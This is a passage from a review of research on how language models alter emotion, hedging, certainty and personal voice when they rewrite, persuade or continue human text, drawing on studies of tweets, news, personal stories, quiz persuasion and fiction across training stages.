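The models' paragraphs were slightly more often neutral and slightly more often joyful, and they showed less disgust and fear. So even without assistant training, the models' news was slightly more pleasant. The differences were only a few percentage points, far smaller than in the Portuguese study. Assistant training may not explain that gap, because the studies also used different languages, models and measures. For example, a label for a whole paragraph can stay the same even when the paragraph's share of emotional words doubles.

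Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that base models blur the differences between genres, which would make their news more like average text. They also found that fear became more common as LLaMA models grew from 13 to 65 billion parameters, which brought the larger models' articles closer to the human ones.

### Do strong emotions simply have further to fall?

The tweet and news results may differ because models shift text toward a moderately positive tone whatever the source, making angry tweets calmer and dry reports warmer. The Portuguese study fits this idea, because affective words increased less in false news, which people often write to provoke, than in factual news. For example, if a model always used 6 affective words per 100, and human-written factual news had 3 and false news had 4, the increases would be 100% and 50%, close to the observed ones. Anger words also fell more in false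 news. However, the researchers didn't test whether the most emotional articles changed most.

The most direct test of how closely models follow the sentiment of their sources used summaries of film reviews. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024) took films with mixed reviews, removed the positive or the negative ones in steps of 10%, and measured how much the summary's sentiment changed. In human-written summaries, sentiment changed about as much as it did in the reviews. In the models' summaries it changed less, and it shifted substantially only after a large change in the reviews. Similar dampening would bring strongly positive or negative tweets closer to neutral, but the study tested older models, and it tested them on summarizing rather than rephrasing.

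Two other studies give weaker support. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), models replied to Reddit comments or continued them. A considerable share of the texts prompted by angry, fearful or sad comments were neutral or positive, and some positive comments led to neutral texts. But a reply has a different purpose from a rewrite, and a calm reply to an angry person may be appropriate. *DSIPA* (2026), a method for detecting text written by models, has a model rewrite a text in a neutral tone and measures how much its sentiment changes. Human texts change more than model texts, as expected if they contain more emotion to remove. Because the prompt asked for neutrality, this result doesn't show what models do when a user only wants a better sentence.

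Part of the shift in the tweets may also be a statistical effect that any rewriter would produce. A tweet can get an extreme score because it happens to contain several words that VADER rates highly. A rephrased version that expresses the same feeling will tend to contain fewer of those words and get a milder score. Having people rephrase the same tweets would show how much of the shift is due to the models.

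### Do factual texts have room to rise?

Human answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, show little emotion. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) classified 96% of them as neutral, compared with 97% of ChatGPT's answers and 79% of LLaMA-2's. Another 20% of LLaMA-2's answers were positive. Thirteen of the human answers were negative, while none of ChatGPT's were.

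LLaMA-2 thus followed the theory's prediction, but ChatGPT did not, although emotional tone had the same room to rise in both cases. At least in this older generation, how much emotion a model adds to a dry subject depends on the model. Llama 3.3, a later model from the same family, also added the most affective words in the Portuguese study. Ha and O'Donoghue found that machine-generated texts were generally slightly more positive than human ones, both on a wider range of questions and in stories based on material from psychology experiments.

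### Do the measures explain the difference?

A sentiment score such as VADER's can stay near neutral when positive and negative words both increase, which may be what happened in the edited opinion essays. That doesn't explain the news result, because positive words increased much more than negative ones. If a journalist's article had 2 positive and 1.5 negative words per 100, Mistral's increases for factual news would raise those to about 4.4 and 1.8. The gap would grow from 0.5 to 2.6 per 100, so a sentiment score would probably rise as well.

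The task is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. A model that rephrases a tweet only has to reword the author's content, while a model that writes an article from a short description has to supply its own, and seems to add remarks about importance and progress. Edited essays fall in between, because a prompt to revise or expand an essay leaves the model free to add arguments. None of these studies separates the effect of the task from that of the source. To do that, researchers would need to have the same model rephrase a set of tweets and news articles, have it write new versions of them from short descriptions, and then score all the texts with the same tools.

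## Personal stories rewritten by models: the loss of individual voice

People also ask models to improve stories about their own lives. In these stories, a contraction or a run-on sentence can convey as much feeling as an emotion word. One writer ended an account of a breakup with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The new sentence keeps all the emotion words but sounds calmer.

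### 300 stories and three prompts

To measure such changes, van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories. The stories average 244 words. They include transcribed oral histories, posts from Reddit and Facebook, and recollections from a research collection called Hippocorpus. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, which makes 2,700 rewrites:

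| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic | "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." |
| Rewrite-only | "Please rewrite the following story." |
| Voice-preserving | The generic prompt, but preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone" |

Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 markers, in four groups. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "I", which people use without much thought and which therefore help to identify an author. The vocabulary markers measure how varied and how long the words are. A third group covers sentence length and punctuation, and the last covers signs of an informal, personal style. The table gives the average changes across the three models under the generic prompt:

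| Group | Marker | Change (%) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | Share of text made up of the 50 most common words | −11.5 | −1.76 |
| | Share of function words | −8.4 | −1.13 |
| Vocabulary | Richness, based on words used only once | +32.7 | +1.74 |
| | Diversity, based on how soon words repeat | +52.7 | +1.59 |
| | Word length | +8.5 | +1.50 |
| | Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2 | +1.37 |
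| | Repetition of words | −19.9 | −0.91 |
| Sentences and punctuation | Commas | +66.6 | +1.40 |
| | Dashes | +325.7 | +1.12 |
| | Sentence length | +7.1 | +0.33 |
| Personal style | Emotion words | +14.4 | +0.58 |
| | First-person pronouns | −8.6 | −0.57 |
| | Contractions | −31.4 | −0.48 |

The effect size d expresses a change relative to how much the texts vary:

d = average change ÷ standard deviation

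A d of 0.8 or more counts as large, and even a small percentage change can produce one. Word length rose by only 8.5%, but it varies so little between stories that d is 1.50. Contractions fell by 31.4%, but d is only −0.48 because the change varied widely between stories.

The two figures are also not strictly comparable, because van Nuenen divided by the standard deviation of the changes for the last three markers and by the standard deviation of the texts for the other ten.

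### More emotion words and fewer contractions

All three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction, but Claude and Gemini moved them much further than GPT-5.4 did. The average absolute value of d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. For emotion words, first-person pronouns and contractions, van Nuenen reports the size of the change only as an average over the three models.

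Van Nuenen counted emotion words with the NRC lexicon and found that their density rose by 14.4%. Emotion words also became more common in the edited student essays. Part of the rise in the stories probably comes from grammar again, because fewer function words leave a larger share for other words. If half of the words in a story are function words, an 8.4% fall in their share would by itself raise the density of emotion words by about 8%, more than half of the observed rise.

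First-person pronouns fell much less in the personal stories than pronouns in general did in the student essays. A story with 12 first-person pronouns per 100 words would still have about 11 after a model rewrote it, probably because it's hard to tell a story about yourself without "I".

The fall in contractions depends on the model and the kind of story. GPT-5.4 removed contractions from the oral histories but added some to the recollections and Reddit posts. Van Nuenen suggests that models move both formal and informal texts towards a common level of formality. That explanation fits the recollections, which had the fewest contractions to begin with, but not GPT-5.4's rewrites of the Reddit posts, which started with the most and gained more.

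A human editor would also cut repetition and spell out contractions, especially in a transcript of someone talking. The experiment includes no human revisions, so it can't show how much of the change is specific to models.

None of the 13 markers counts hedges, but one of the published examples shows a clear change in certainty. In an oral history, a finance executive advised listeners to "try to go toward an area" that gives a broad perspective, and said "I wouldn't just shut yourself off" to opportunities. Gemini rewrote these suggestions as firm instructions, changing the first to "I always advise" and the second to "I urge you never to close yourself off". Van Nuenen chose the examples for their large changes, so they don't show how often this happens.

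### From living through events to looking back on them

Five further markers measure how narrators position themselves towards what happened. The table gives the average d for two of the prompts:

| Marker | Generic prompt | Voice-preserving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with verbs of action or perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person actions, such as "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
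| Causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

In stories rewritten under the generic prompt, narrators say less about what they did and saw and more about how they later interpreted it. For example, a writer might say "I ran back because I heard my sister shouting", which a model might change to "Looking back, I now realize the depth of my concern for my sister". The second version names the emotion and would score higher on an emotion-word count, but the reader no longer experiences the moment with the narrator.

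These effects are small to medium, and the fall in causal words may be partly an artefact of the measure. Van Nuenen counted them per sentence, and Claude added about nine sentences to each story, so the rate would fall even if Claude kept every "because" in the original. Phrases of hindsight became more common even though they were also counted per sentence, so the evidence for that change is stronger.

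### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

Removing the word "improve", which could have encouraged the models to polish, made little difference. The average size of d was 1.11 under the generic prompt and 1.16 when the prompt said only "rewrite".

Asking for the author's voice helped more, reducing the average by 32% to 0.76. The reduction was 38% for GPT-5.4, 28% for Claude and 33% for Gemini. But most markers still moved in the same direction as before. Vocabulary diversity, for example, rose by 35% instead of 53%. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length. In the rewrites by GPT-5.4 and Claude, contractions became slightly more common and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

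The effect was probably limited partly because the voice-preserving prompt still included an instruction to improve the story. If improving a story means using varied vocabulary and careful punctuation, a model has to balance those changes against the author's habits. No prompt limited the models to correcting errors, or included an instruction to preserve the author's voice without also improving the story.

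The prompt cut the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts limit what models add more than what they remove. This makes sense, because a model can easily avoid adding a metaphor, but to keep the author's function words it has to keep much of the author's sentence structure, which is hard to do while rewriting.

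The results only partly fit this explanation. Models also tend to remove contractions and descriptions of action, yet the prompt brought the average loss of both close to zero. Models add phrases of hindsight, and the prompt reduced this effect by only a third. The prompt also mentioned "emotional tone", which may be why it worked so well for emotion words. A prompt that mentioned first-person pronouns might protect those too.

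With the voice-preserving prompt, Claude changed the average story less than with the generic prompt, but made the stories more similar to each other. Van Nuenen measured how widely the texts were spread across 58 features of style. Claude's rewrites were 9% less spread out than the originals under the generic prompt and 16% less under the voice-preserving prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little or no such increase in similarity between the two prompts.

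In one example, a writer who had cheered up a stranger online wrote that they felt "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude was asked to preserve the writer's voice, but changed this to "genuinely, quietly happy" and added "Something inside me shifted". Claude seems to have replaced the writer's voice with a literary idea of how a personal voice sounds. If it does this for many writers, their stories will resemble each other even though each one sounds personal.

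Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match a rewrite to its original by style alone, using word length and patterns of letters. The program picked the most similar of the 300 originals, so a random guess would be right 0.3% of the time. Under the generic prompt, it was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Little of the measured style survived, though anyone who read the stories could still match them by their content.

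### Clues to personality and distress

Psychologists use word counts to study how people differ. People who score high on neuroticism, for instance, tend to use more negative emotion words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, tests whether rewriting by language models weakens such links. The researchers had three old models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B) rewrite texts by people whose traits they already knew, including student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress.

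One set consists of 711 short essays reacting to news stories. The writers had filled in an empathy questionnaire with a scale for personal distress, which measures how anxious people tend to feel when others are in trouble. In the original essays, the correlation between distress and the share of affective words was .13. After the models rephrased the essays, it was .06 for Gemini, .07 for GPT-3.5 and .09 for Llama. When the models were instead prompted to fix the grammar and make other necessary revisions, the correlations were .08, .06 and .12, in the same order.

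All six figures are lower than the original, which suggests a real loss, but the evidence is weaker than 711 essays would normally provide because only 57 people wrote them. Sourati and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of .06 to .20 for the original correlation, about what 711 independent authors would produce. With 57 authors who wrote one essay each, the interval would run from about −.13 to .38. The correct interval is somewhere between these two in width, so the original correlation may itself be due to chance.

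In the originals, people with higher distress used more tentative words, but this link remained significant in only two of the six sets of rewrites. People with more concern for others used fewer tentative words, and that link remained in five of the six. In 2,348 student essays, each by a different author, the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words did not weaken when GPT-3.5 rephrased them (.19 before and .20 after).

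Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewrites. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average:

| Trait | Originals | Rewrites | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | .658 | .602 | .514 |
| Empathy, all scales | .657 | .603 | .541 |
| Personal distress | .637 | .554 | .518 |
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 |

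For personal distress, the classifiers' advantage over guessing fell from .119 to .036, a drop of about 70%. The rewrites may have lost less information about distress than this suggests, because a classifier trained on one style often does worse on another, even if the clues are still there in a different form. Training new classifiers on the rewrites would show how much information is gone. The correlations avoid this problem because the researchers recalculated them for each set of rewrites.

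According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, language-based assessments could become less reliable in fields such as mental healthcare and recruitment. Word counts of this kind were never reliable for judging individuals, since a correlation of .13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in distress. The loss matters more for research on large groups, where weak correlations can still be informative.

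### Fewer tentative words and fewer certain ones

The same experiments show how the models changed certainty and emotion directly. The clearest figures come from speeches by 710 members of Congress. The table shows LIWC words per 100 after a prompt to rephrase, averaged over men and women or, for certain words, over the two parties:

| Category | Originals | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
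| Tentative | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Certain | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Affective | 4.70 | 5.72 | 5.83 | 6.00 |

All three models cut tentative words by about a third and words of certainty by more than half, while increasing affective words by 22% to 28%. Gemini 1.5 similarly cut both hedges and boosters in student essays.

These speeches are long, and some date from the nineteenth century, so the models may have condensed or modernized them. Affective words also became more common when GPT-3.5 rephrased the student essays, the Facebook posts and the reactions to news. But swearing fell sharply in the student essays and Facebook posts. Anger words also became less common in both, though they became more common in the speeches.

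### Can people put their own style back?

Writers may be able to restore their own voice by editing a model's draft. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people, using texts for which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four other texts, they listed some details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it to sound like themselves.

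The researchers measured style with a program that places texts by the same author close together. To test the program, they gave it one of a person's two unassisted texts and had it look for the other among 81 candidates. It ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Participants' edits made the drafts more like their own writing (effect size 0.55) and less like a model's (0.41). The drafts also moved closer to each participant's own style than to other people's, so the edits did more than make the text sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participant's own (1.43).

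Most people did not seem to notice. They rated the edited texts just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone (a difference of 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly with the program's scores (.24). After the experiment, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when personal style matters.

People tended to fix the features that are easiest to see. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and participants removed 23% of the long dashes. They rarely changed less obvious ones. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" were common in the drafts and almost absent from the unassisted texts, but people cut each one from only two of the 15 to 30 places where it appeared.

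Some of the edits restored hedges or toned down emotion. One draft apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant included the sentence "I regret causing you pain." The participant replaced this with regret for upsetting the friend and "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The new sentence is less solemn, more specific and sounds more like a particular person. Someone else shortened "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But another participant added "She will forever be a part of our lives", so a phrase that looks like a model's cliché can also be a person's own choice.

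The program measures style differently from how a person judges it, and the participants may have been right to trust their own judgment. One participant never put a space after a comma, a habit many people would not count as part of their voice. When this person added two lines to a draft, with the same habit and a typo, the draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With the errors corrected, it would have been 0.70.

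Other features of the design could have biased the results in either direction. The unassisted texts were for different tasks from the edited ones, which may have made the edited texts look less personal than they were. But Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the results describe people who made at least some effort. The details were also invented, and nobody was going to receive the letters. A person apologizing to a real friend might edit more carefully, and the friend might notice phrases that the writer missed, but the researchers did not ask any readers.

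## Persuasive advice in a quiz: fewer hedges and more persuaded listeners

Readers may be more likely to believe a model if it sounds surer than a person would. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared models with human persuaders in a quiz, then counted the hedges and emphatic words each used to look for an explanation of the results. The models hedged less and were often more persuasive, but the experiment can't show that their wording made them more persuasive.

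### Advice toward right and wrong answers

The main experiment had 1,242 participants in the United States. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted by text with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a civilization called "Shiamesh", and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

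For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help. Everyone received £5, and the researchers paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive people and the 75 most accurate quiz takers.

In a follow-up, 374 people took a similar quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the main experiment, using only the types of question that both quizzes included. The table shows compliance, the percentage of answers that matched the persuader's goal:

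| Advice | All questions: humans | All questions: Claude | Shared types: humans | Shared types: Claude | Shared types: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the right answer | 85.1 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| Toward the wrong answer | 35.4 | 45.7 | 28.2 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall | 59.9 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders, both when arguing for correct answers and when arguing for wrong ones. DeepSeek's lead over the humans was significant only for wrong answers, and the evidence for it is weaker because the two groups of quiz takers came from separate experiments.

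Compliance overstates the effect of bad advice because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so accuracy is a better measure. Misleading advice reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 55.1% when it came from Claude and to 62.4% when it came from human persuaders. Good advice raised accuracy to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a person.

Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but compliance with its advice fell by about one point per question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers seem to have grown wary after noticing an error, although they didn't learn the right answers until the end. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports less of this wariness. After four conversations with a model that was always wrong, 48% of people who had received no feedback still let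 it talk them out of a right answer on the fifth question, compared with 21% of those who had received feedback.

### Which words the researchers counted

The human persuaders used roughly 40% more hedges per word than the models. But Claude wrote about 70 words per question while the human persuaders wrote about 14, so Claude's quiz takers probably read more than three times as many hedges in total.

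Liu and colleagues use "booster" in a narrower sense than the studies of student essays. Their boosters express a high degree of something, as "very" does, and they count words for the top of a scale, such as "completely", separately as maximizers:

| Marker | Words on the list | Claude compared with humans, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | About 95 entries, including "may", "perhaps", "would", "about" and "in my opinion" | 0.60 fewer |
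| Boosters | so, too, very, much, really, right, well, deeply, heavily, highly, strongly, widely, largely, increasingly, significantly | 0.46 fewer |
| Maximizers | absolutely, completely, entirely, extremely, fully, perfectly, totally, ultimately | 0.15 more |

These lists are a poor measure of certainty. "Largely" is on both the hedge list and the booster list. The program would have counted "well" as a booster when a human persuader wrote "I know him well" about the painter Edvard Munch. The most important omission is "definitely", which is on neither list of emphatic words, even though Liu and colleagues give it as an example of a maximizer. Claude used it twice in one short chat about Munch, so the counts may miss much of the models' confidence.

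The models were also prompted to be brief and casual, to add no disclaimers, and to say, if asked, that they were guiding their partner toward the right answer. Their wording in the quiz is therefore weak evidence of how they write when they aren't told to persuade.

### How the mediation analysis works

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to see whether wording could explain Claude's advantage. This method estimates how much of a difference between two groups is due to a measured feature, such as the density of maximizers.

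The indirect effect is the product of two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is the effect of the persuader on the wording. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the human persuaders. The second, b, is the link between wording and compliance after allowing for the type of persuader. One additional maximizer per 100 words went with 10.4 points more compliance. The indirect effect is therefore about 1.5 points.

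The researchers then put five features into one model, which divides Claude's total advantage as follows:

total advantage = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects

7.93 = 1.73 + 6.20

| Feature | Indirect effect (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 4.84 | No |
| Maximizers | 1.41 | Yes |
| Boosters | 0.30 | No |
| Hedges | −0.18 | No |
| Sentiment | −0.17 | No |

In this model, maximizers account for about 18% of the advantage and hedges account for none. The estimate for length is more than three times the one for maximizers, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate.

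The difference in maximizers is also very small, at 0.15 per 100 words, or about one extra maximizer in everything Claude wrote during a ten-question quiz. To add 1.41 points of compliance, that one word would have to change one answer for about one in seven quiz takers.

### Why the analysis can't show that confident wording caused the persuasion

The experiment randomly assigned who talked to Claude, so it shows that Claude persuaded more people. But it did not randomize how many maximizers each person read, so b measures only a correlation, which could have several explanations.

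The quiz takers could have influenced the persuaders' wording. If someone writes "I think that's right", a persuader may reply "absolutely", which raises the maximizer count after the person has agreed. The mix of questions could also matter, because a quiz taker who happened to get more honest advice would comply more often, and persuaders may write more emphatically when defending the truth.

Maximizers may also occur alongside other persuasive features. In the chat about Munch, Claude described the face in *The Scream* and mentioned the painting's auction price, while the human persuader said only that Munch painted it. If persuaders who say "totally" also give more details like these, some of the effect attributed to maximizers may come from the details.

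DeepSeek's results give another reason for doubt. It used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation again in a much larger study of 18,978 conversations, most about British political issues. The models were again more persuasive than people, including champion debaters, and again used fewer hedges. But this time they also used fewer boosters and maximizers, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage in persuasion.

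The models' lead seems to depend on length and speed rather than on emphatic words. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Even with coaching, the debaters moved opinions 4.1 points less than the models on a 100-point scale. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, the gap disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of saying more.

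### Experiments that change only the certainty

A better test of confident wording keeps the content fixed and assigns the wording at random. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did this with 304 people, who rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a model's answer. The researchers first generated neutral answers, then had a model add either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or confident phrases such as "Undoubtedly". They measured how far each rating moved toward the model's view:

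belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is +1 if the model supports the claim and −1 if the model opposes it. If a person moves from 40 to 55 after the model supports a claim, the shift is 15.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether a confident tone makes people less critical. Each of 800 people read one explanation of a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted errors in most of the explanations and set the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

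| Tone | Belief shift (Wu and colleagues) | Reported an error, % (Park and colleagues) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 13.2 | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, neutral and confident answers both shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones. Neutral answers also made people switch sides more often than hedged answers did, but confident answers did not. The researchers don't report a direct test of neutral against confident answers, so the apparent disadvantage of confident answers could be due to chance.

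The model's factual answers were always correct, so its hedges didn't reflect real doubt and made people trust good information less. Readers are still sensible to believe a claim less after "I'm not sure", because a hedge is information about how reliable the answer is. These hedges were stronger than a single "may", so a rewrite that deletes one "may" would probably have a smaller effect.

Park and colleagues found that a confident tone made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed their agreement or trust. The reporting rates seem to include explanations without errors, in which 15.5% of readers reported one anyway. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, though most of it is probably readers reporting fewer of the planted errors.

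Together, the two experiments show that expressed certainty can affect readers even when the content stays the same. They also suggest that removing hedges affects belief more than adding emphasis does. A text with few hedges and little emphasis, like ChatGPT's essays, could therefore be more persuasive than a heavily hedged one. The same effect would make certainty inflation in medical text riskier.

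### Emphasis and hesitancy in longer arguments

Persuaders in a quiz have little room to discuss evidence. *Saying More Than They Know*, which distinguishes performed from justified hesitancy, examines longer arguments and tries to measure how far their emphasis exceeds their evidence. It covers 225 texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

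A model marked three kinds of feature in each text. Rhetorical devices include rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases. Genuine markers show how likely a claim is or what supports it, as "probably" and "according to" do. Performed markers, such as "deeply nuanced", sound careful without identifying what is uncertain. The study combines the number of each per sentence into a score called form-meaning divergence:

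divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed markers) ÷ (genuine markers + 1)

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Groups of three per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

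The models had significantly higher divergence scores than either human group, and the four models did not differ significantly from each other. But the score is a questionable measure of unsupported emphasis. The models' average is 1.9 times the experts', and they use performed markers at twice the experts' rate, which could produce almost all of that difference. Genuine markers have little influence on the score because 1 is added to them in the denominator, making it 1.28 for experts and 1.24 for models.

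A text can also exaggerate wildly and still score zero if it contains no performed markers. The paper's example of an overstated claim, a sentence about sleep loss that begins "Without question", would score zero. The separate counts are more informative than the combined score. They show the doubled rate of performed markers, and also that the models used more genuine markers than the non-experts but fewer than the experts.

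Even these counts may be inaccurate, because the study did not fully check the model's annotations against human ones. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The paper suggests that this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction could instead have encouraged it, since a model can easily appear to comply by adding a phrase like "deeply nuanced". The instruction may also explain why 24% of the models' texts left the question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts'.

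## Fiction continued at four stages of training: where emotion is muted

Most experiments on certainty and emotion compare people with finished assistants, so they can't show when in training the differences arise. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of one model, saved at successive points in training, by having each continue the same human stories. The base model wrote far more sentences expressing anger, surprise and similar feelings than the human writers did, while the finished assistant wrote fewer. The gap between the assistant and the human writers was about three times as large for stories from *The New Yorker* as for amateur fiction.

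### One model at four points in its training

Li and colleagues used four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data and the versions between base model and assistant.

The four versions of Olmo have the same size, design and initial training data. A difference between two of them must therefore come from the training in between, unless the researchers also changed the prompt, as they did between the first two versions. Comparing two companies' assistants could not isolate the effect of post-training, because the assistants also differ in size, design and initial training data. If one wrote calmer stories, the reason might be that its initial training data contained fewer thrillers.

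### Stories by professionals and amateurs

The largest collection has 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, all under 5,000 words. Another 230 come from Tell Me a Story, which 28 writers wrote from prompts in workshops, with feedback and revision. The last 100 come from StoryStar, a free website where anyone can publish.

The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from each cut, about 67,000 in total, and the researchers compared these with the author's own ending. This task falls between rewriting and writing from scratch, because the model has to invent what happens next but the author has already set the characters, the situation and the tone.

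### Labelling the emotion in each sentence

A classifier gave every sentence one of 28 labels, such as anger, joy or neutral. It originally learned from Reddit comments, so the researchers adapted it to fiction with sentences from literary prose that GPT-5.5 had labelled. They then grouped the labels:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust |
| Surprise-curiosity | Surprise, curiosity, confusion, realization |
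| Neutral | Neutral |

"Conflict" here means hostile feeling in a sentence, not a fight in the plot. Li and colleagues describe conflict and surprise-curiosity together as high-intensity emotion, a loose name because it covers mild annoyance and confusion but not terror or grief.

Three people labelled 1,000 sentences to check the GPT-5.5 labels used to train the classifier. Their agreement with GPT-5.5 was fairly good, at 0.68, where 1 is perfect, but this does not measure how well people agree with the classifier itself. The classifier matched GPT-5.5 on 66% of a separate set of 1,000 sentences, and it found only about half of those that GPT-5.5 had put in the conflict and surprise-curiosity groups. Its percentages are therefore rough, and comparisons between them are more reliable than any single figure.

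### What changed at each stage

The table shows the percentage of sentences with each kind of label in the *New Yorker* continuations:

| Label | Authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise-curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Both of these | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
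| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest change, cutting conflict by 36 percentage points and raising neutral sentences by 22. Much of this change removed an excess, because the base model had almost twice the authors' share of high-intensity sentences. After supervised fine-tuning, the share was 36.6%, not far below the authors' 41.0%, but with half as much conflict and more surprise-curiosity.

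Most of the gap between the assistant and the authors appeared at the next stage, preference optimisation, which lowered the high-intensity share by another 14.6 points, mainly by halving surprise-curiosity. Reinforcement learning then lowered the share by only 1.3 points.

On conflict and surprise-curiosity, the finished model was closer to the human authors than the base model was. On neutral sentences it was slightly further away, at 16.4 points above the human authors, while the base model was 15.5 points below. Li and colleagues write that the finished model was further away on all three of these main measures, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences.

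The muting is also selective. Sentences expressing fear and sadness became slightly more common than in the authors' endings, and warm ones slightly less common. This differs from earlier findings that models write cheerful fiction. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 study whose model-written stories were "homogeneously positive", and *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found friendlier relationships between characters in models' science fiction than in people's. When people and models wrote stories together in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), the models matched the human's emotional tone but made it more positive. The finished Olmo model seems to avoid hostility and surprise more than unhappiness. Its task may explain part of the difference from earlier findings, because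 a model that continues a sad story has less freedom to make it happier than one that invents its own.

### Sentence length and the position of the cut

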